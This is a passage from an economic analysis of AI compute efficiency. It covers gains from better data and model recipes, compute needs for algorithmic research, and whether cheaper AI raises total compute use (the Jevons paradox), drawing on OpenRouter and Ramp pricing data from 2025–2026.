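The researchers couldn't compare losses, because some datasets are easier to predict than others, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newest model recipe a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the sum of these gains. Over six years, the gains average 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for models.

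The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, so the two overlap heavily when measured as savings in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with individual components. The benchmark scores, however, were almost additive, and separate effects for data and model explained 88% of the variation between combinations.

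The estimate for data depends on the chosen benchmarks. Training on The Pile, which is more varied and includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Much of that material probably helps little with general multiple-choice questions in English, and a programming test could have reversed the result. The estimate for models may also be too low, because contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun saved much more without changing the training text. However, they tuned their methods for one small model and one target, whereas published recipes have to work for larger models too.

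The two researchers think model research mainly made larger training runs possible, so compute savings are the wrong measure of what it achieved. As models and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can spend too long waiting for each other. Work on these problems may save little compute in a small model, but developers couldn't train a large one without it.

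Data on chip utilization fit this view. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published figures showing that Google's PaLM used 46% of its chips' peak speed in 2022, with about 6,000 chips, and Meta's Llama 3.1 used 38–43% in 2024, with 16,000. Engineers had to do a great deal of work to keep that share roughly constant as the number of chips grew, but that work would not show up as a gain in a measure of compute per task.

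Data improvements may also help large models less than small ones. A small model can store only so much, so removing poor text leaves more room for useful text, while a large model can learn from the whole collection. Forethought cites research in which filtering the data helped when compute was low but did harm when compute was high enough. If that holds for commercial models, some of the 12-fold gain would disappear at their scale. The supply of public text is also limited, and most newer collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages.

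Byrnes breaks down the savings in a similar way for nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training a model to that level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with nanochat, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes offers this breakdown as a sanity check based on an informed guess, so it adds little independent evidence for the role of data.

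### How much compute does it take to find better methods?

Total compute could also affect efficiency because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 improvements to pre-training in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for nine of them used negligible compute. For the rest, the compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38).

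Barnett then asked which of these improvements researchers could still have developed under strict limits on compute. One limit was the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and the other was the computing capacity of eight H100 chips. About half of the improvements fell within each limit. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

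Counting improvements doesn't show how much efficiency would be lost under a limit on compute, because some improvements matter far more than others. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, so researchers could have developed the transformer even if their experiments had been limited to eight H100s. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its benefit came later, when developers used it in much larger models. In that case, a limit on training compute would have prevented most of the gain.

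Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on and later tests at larger scale. The larger tests can be essential. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, made little difference until models became large, and finding it took many expensive training runs. But Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they might need less compute than the papers used.

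Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that researchers can often predict large-scale results from small experiments. As evidence, he points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Barnett expects the median improvement to require about 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s by 2028 if trends continue. Limits that would once have had little effect could then matter much more.

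### What if compute stopped growing?

The effect of frozen compute depends on where the savings come from.

| Main source of the savings | If compute stopped growing |
|---|---|
| New methods that help equally at every scale | Savings continue as long as researchers find such methods |
| Existing methods that help more at larger scale | Measured gains from these methods stop growing |
| Better data | Savings continue until developers can no longer improve the data |
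| Small models that learn from larger ones | Small models approach the best large ones, and then this source runs out |

The last row shows the most direct way rising total compute can reduce the compute needed per task. Byrnes thinks distillation from ever-better large models explains most of the threefold yearly fall in inference compute. In a hypothetical example, one developer distills an older large model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and another distills a newer, better one into a 40-billion-parameter model. If the two small models perform equally well, the second needs 60% less compute per token. A commenter objected that distillation gives only a one-time saving, since it improves small models by about the same amount in each generation. But distilling a better large model can still let developers reach an old score with a smaller model.

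Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much the methods in the first two rows would have improved efficiency if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain would have been 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, compared with 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months, under the actual growth in compute. Even the slower rate is probably too optimistic for the future, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch to transformers.

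Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a deliberately extreme formula to show how progress could stop:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

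They also explain why this could be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Methods that worked best with fixed compute would have attracted less interest. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for such methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do. Past data can't show how many they would find, because no leading company has worked with fixed compute for long.

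The effect on research could be more gradual. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra compute speeds up research more. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency does too.

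If E stops growing, efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller factor each year. With β = 1, for example, it rises by the same amount each year. If it starts at 10 and gains 3 a year, it reaches 13, 16 and then 19, so the yearly factor falls from 1.30 to 1.23 and then 1.19. The task still needs less compute every year, but efficiency no longer grows exponentially.

This model assumes that compute limits research more than the number or skill of researchers does. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test whether more research labour, including work by AI systems, can make up for a lack of compute. Labour substitutes well for compute in their baseline model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The evidence doesn't show which model is right. Data could also be a constraint, although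 Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that it would slow AI-driven progress rather than stop it.

The closest thing to a real test of whether progress depends on scale is the pause in the growth of the largest training runs after GPT-4.5. Models kept improving with little increase in training compute, which Epoch AI considers easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. Progress therefore doesn't require a larger training run every year. But the companies' total compute kept growing several-fold a year, which gave researchers more for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the pause doesn't show whether models would keep improving if total compute stopped growing.

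## Does cheaper AI cause more compute to be used?

When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, but total compute rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the compute per task falls. It is unclear whether that happens. The best estimates of how buyers respond within days of a price drop suggest that use grows too little. Over the past year, use has grown far more than prices have fallen, but models also became much more capable, so cheaper AI may not be the main cause.

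### The dispute over DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. According to Epoch AI, V3 took about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer advanced chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. The paradox occurs when the extra use exceeds the original saving.

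Demand for chips kept growing. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled during 2025. Nvidia's chief executive said that cloud chips were sold out, and Amazon's called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking" (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*, August 2026). Rents for AI chips at specialised cloud companies rose 48% in a year, according to Tunguz's *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026). Older chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so rising rents suggest that demand was growing faster than supply.

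The predictions of falling demand were wrong, but that doesn't prove Nadella was right, because companies might have bought at least as many chips without DeepSeek's methods.

### When does a saving raise the total?

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor E, so each task needs 1/E of the compute it used to, and the price falls by the same factor. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly use responds to price. If e is constant, use grows by a factor of E^e. Total compute is the compute per task times the number of uses, so

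new total ÷ old total = (1/E) × E^e = E^(e − 1).

Total compute rises if e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The results below are for a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total compute compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |

Even with an elasticity of 0.5, people use AI more than three times as much, but total compute still falls by about two thirds.

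This formula holds only if prices fall solely because tasks need less compute. Cheaper chips and lower markups also reduce prices, which encourages use without reducing the compute per task. If they cut the price by a further factor of H, total compute is multiplied by (E × H)^e ÷ E. For example, if E = 3, H = 1.5 and e = 0.8, the price falls 4.5-fold and use grows 3.3-fold, so customers use 11% more compute in total while spending 26% less.

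### Why would the largest developers spend more?

The formula treats AI as one product that gets cheaper, but better methods also make new products possible. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods: the access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect, where each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget.

GPT-3 is an example of the access effect. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. More developers could then afford to train such a model, but total spending on these models would grow only if developers trained more than ten times as many.

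The performance effect matters most to the developers with the largest budgets, because they can reach levels of performance nobody has reached. Pilz and colleagues expect these developers to keep discovering new capabilities first, unless performance approaches a ceiling. Being first can bring lasting advantages, such as a large user base. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead in performance can be very profitable.

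A better method doesn't necessarily make each extra dollar buy more performance. In Amodei's coding example, a method that is twice as efficient raises the $10 million model's score from 40% to about 46% and the $100 million model's from 60% to about 66%, so the extra $90 million buys 20 points either way. Whether the better method justifies spending more therefore depends on what those points are worth. If customers will pay only for a model that solves 65% of the tasks, the $100 million run is worthwhile only with the better method. But if they need 45% and have no use for more, the better method cuts the required budget from about $18 million to $9 million.

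Methods that help more at larger scale strengthen the case for spending more on compute, because they make extra compute more productive. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations to keep improving performance at scales nobody has tried.

When prices fall, buyers can also switch to better models instead of saving money. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The cheapest model at GPT-4's level had become about 1,000 times cheaper in two years, but the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Many had moved to better models.

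### Computers as a precedent

In a 2025 essay responding to the DeepSeek dispute, Epoch AI argued that more efficient algorithms would increase spending on AI compute. But it didn't accept as proof the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. Most studies of modern energy use find that the extra use caused by greater efficiency is too small to cancel the saving. The effect also varies by market, since more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just reduced costs.

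According to Epoch AI, whether cheaper AI causes more compute to be used depends on how readily buyers substitute it for other things, especially human labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy's spending if this elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. As long as AI is a small part of all spending, an elasticity of substitution above 1 is nearly the same condition as a price elasticity above 1.

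The answer can change over time, as it did for computers. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash the share fell, even though computing kept getting cheaper, and Epoch AI now puts it at about 0.6%.

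This precedent is about spending on computation, which fell as a share of GDP while the amount of computation rose enormously. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it grew almost 6,000-fold in 25 years. Lighting was similar. Tunguz reports that its use grew 25,000-fold while revenue from it stayed flat as a share of GDP.

### The case for saturation

Chip demand is more at risk when the savings come from algorithms, because a better algorithm directly reduces the number of operations per task. People have only so many questions to ask and so much time to read the answers, so someone with a good chatbot may gain little from asking it twice as much, just as someone who owns a phone gains little from a second one. Once nearly everyone has a model that handles their routine tasks well, halving the compute per answer roughly halves the total compute used for answers.

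New uses can delay this point only if they arrive very quickly. If the compute per task falls threefold a year, use has to triple every year to keep total compute constant, or grow 243-fold in five years. Rapid growth so far is weak evidence that growth will continue, because spending on computers also grew for decades before its share of the economy peaked.

Many buyers already have little use for the best models. In late 2025, about 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on the intelligence index Demirer and colleagues used, while the best available model scored above 0.7. People who used AI for translation or trivia mostly chose much weaker models. If these buyers are satisfied with their current quality, further efficiency gains will mainly reduce the compute they use.

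Epoch AI accepts that spending on compute would fall if AI stopped improving at roughly the level of the chatbots of early 2025. Its case for continued growth is that AI could do much of the work people are now paid to do. Agents can work for hours without anyone reading each step, so human attention limits their use much less than it limits the use of chatbots. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, 100 times the share that goes to computing hardware. If AI could replace workers in every job, companies would have a reason to raise spending on compute toward the amount they now pay in wages. Spending could therefore rise 100-fold, but only if AI becomes good enough at most of that work.

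### Longer jobs and many more tokens

Agents have already increased how much AI people use. OpenRouter processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, 25 times as many as the year before, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). The company sorts customers' access keys by patterns of use, such as how often software tools are used and how quickly requests follow each other. Keys with agent-like patterns accounted for 19% of all tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026.

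| October 2026 | Human-like keys | Agent-like keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | about 3,500 | 86,200 |
| Turns per conversation | 6 | 112 |
| Requests that use a tool | 1% | 80% |

If each turn is one request, an average agent conversation uses nearly 10 million tokens, compared with about 21,000 for a human one. Such an agent conversation would cost nearly $10 at the average price for agent-like keys in early January, $1.00 per million tokens, and a little over $1 at November's price of $0.12. Lower prices plausibly made many of these jobs worth doing, but models also had to be able to complete them.

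Token counts have grown much faster than the compute used to process them. Agents send their earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so 99% of their tokens are input. Providers can store and reuse the model's earlier processing of this text, which avoids most of the computation. On OpenRouter, an input token that needs new processing costs nearly 8 times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a stored one. Buyers also moved to cheaper models. The share of tokens handled by models with freely available weights rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026.

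Google's token count has also grown faster than the supply of compute. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, which is growth of about 18-fold a year. The capacity of the world's AI chips has grown roughly threefold a year. Unless Google moved a very large share of its chips from other work to serving models, most of the increase must come from using less compute per token.

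### Cause or coincidence?

Efficiency and total compute could rise together even if neither affected the other. Investors who expect AI to become very valuable fund both data centers and the researchers who make models more efficient. Compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, which Epoch AI takes as evidence against the idea that efficiency reduces spending. This increase disproves the claim that efficiency gains always lead to lower spending, but it can't show how much companies would have spent without those gains.

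Better models may also be a common cause of lower costs and higher use. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025, and Tunguz reports that the company's quarterly sales growth then jumped from 48% to 132%. Tunguz infers that the price elasticity is well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, introduced while agents were spreading quickly, so customers may have bought more because it could do more. Some buyers pay higher prices for better models. The price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations.

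Fashion, rather than lower prices, also caused some of the increase in use. In early 2026, companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded employees for their token use.

Simple calculations of elasticity attribute all growth in use to falling prices. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Their token use rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3, using a price index that fell 43%. But the growth in spending and tokens implies that the average price per token fell 58%, which would give an elasticity of about 2.8. Either figure is a true elasticity only if falling prices caused all the growth in use.

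### Measuring the response to price

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model on OpenRouter. Because the model is the same, its quality can't explain why one seller gets more business than another. They used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for each seller's speed and other features.

| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated elasticity |
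|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each seller's usual popularity | 1.11 |

The last estimate is the most credible. Its standard error is 0.22, giving a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate also overstates how much total use responds to price, because a seller that cuts its price attracts customers from other sellers of the same model. OpenRouter's software can also choose the seller automatically, based partly on price. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a separate analysis of OpenRouter data by whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

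From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna models at half price, which created something close to an experiment. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, bringing the total discounts to 60% and 90%. The larger Sol model is a useful comparison because it launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price.

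OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. Dividing the first two figures by Sol's and ignoring the smaller discount in the first three days gives price elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

These figures also include use that switched from other models. Together, Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Their share grew about 11-fold, nearly as much as Luna's token use, so total use on OpenRouter rose by at most a third, including growth that would have happened anyway. If every company's models became cheaper at once, there would be no rivals with unchanged prices to take customers from.

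After the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, but their average daily token use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Some customers may have tried the models because they were cheap and then built them into their products, which is one way use could respond more to price in the long run than in the short run. Only about a third of the customers who had used the models during the discount kept using them, so a small number of heavy users must account for the rise.

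A seller can also cut prices without any efficiency gain, by accepting less profit. In this case the two were at least partly connected. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI credited its price cuts to Sol, which had helped make its inference software more efficient.

### Customers' bills in late 2026

Growth in AI spending slowed sharply in the second half of 2026, even though use kept growing. From early January to late November, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold. But in a four-week comparison in November, tokens rose 39% while spending hardly changed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's simple measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth.

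If spending stays constant as prices fall and nothing else affects demand, the elasticity is 1. If efficiency gains also account for the whole fall in price, total compute stays the same. Kedrosky (2026) goes too far in *Chart of the Day* by describing the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, since at zero lower prices wouldn't increase use at all.

Ramp's data show a similar slowdown. The Chinese financial publication 资本记事 (2026) reports in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* that spending on tokens rose 42% in July, 1.5% in August and September combined, and 1.65% in October. Spending stalled first among the top 1% of customers, who account for 80% of it. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that businesses can now "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done".

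This is the best recent evidence for saturation, since we would expect the heaviest users to find new uses for cheaper AI first. But budgets could also explain it. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among Ramp's customers were paying about $7,500 per employee a month, and that Uber had capped spending at $1,500 per employee. A company that always spends the same budget has an elasticity of 1, because it buys ten times as much when the price falls tenfold. It may have many other uses for AI that it isn't yet willing to pay for.

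Neither dataset covers the whole market. OpenRouter mostly serves software developers. Ramp's card payments exclude large contracts signed directly with AI companies, and they also exclude purchases through cloud providers, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Both datasets leave out the compute that AI developers use for training and research, where better methods may have the strongest effect on spending.

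A fall in demand might show up in chip rents even if it doesn't show up in customers' bills. Some rents had begun to fall by November 2026. SpaceX reduced the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12 per chip per hour, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. This may mean that efficiency has started to grow faster than demand. But Nvidia's next generation of chips is due to arrive in large numbers in 2027, which gives owners of current chips a reason to cut rents even if total demand for compute is still rising.
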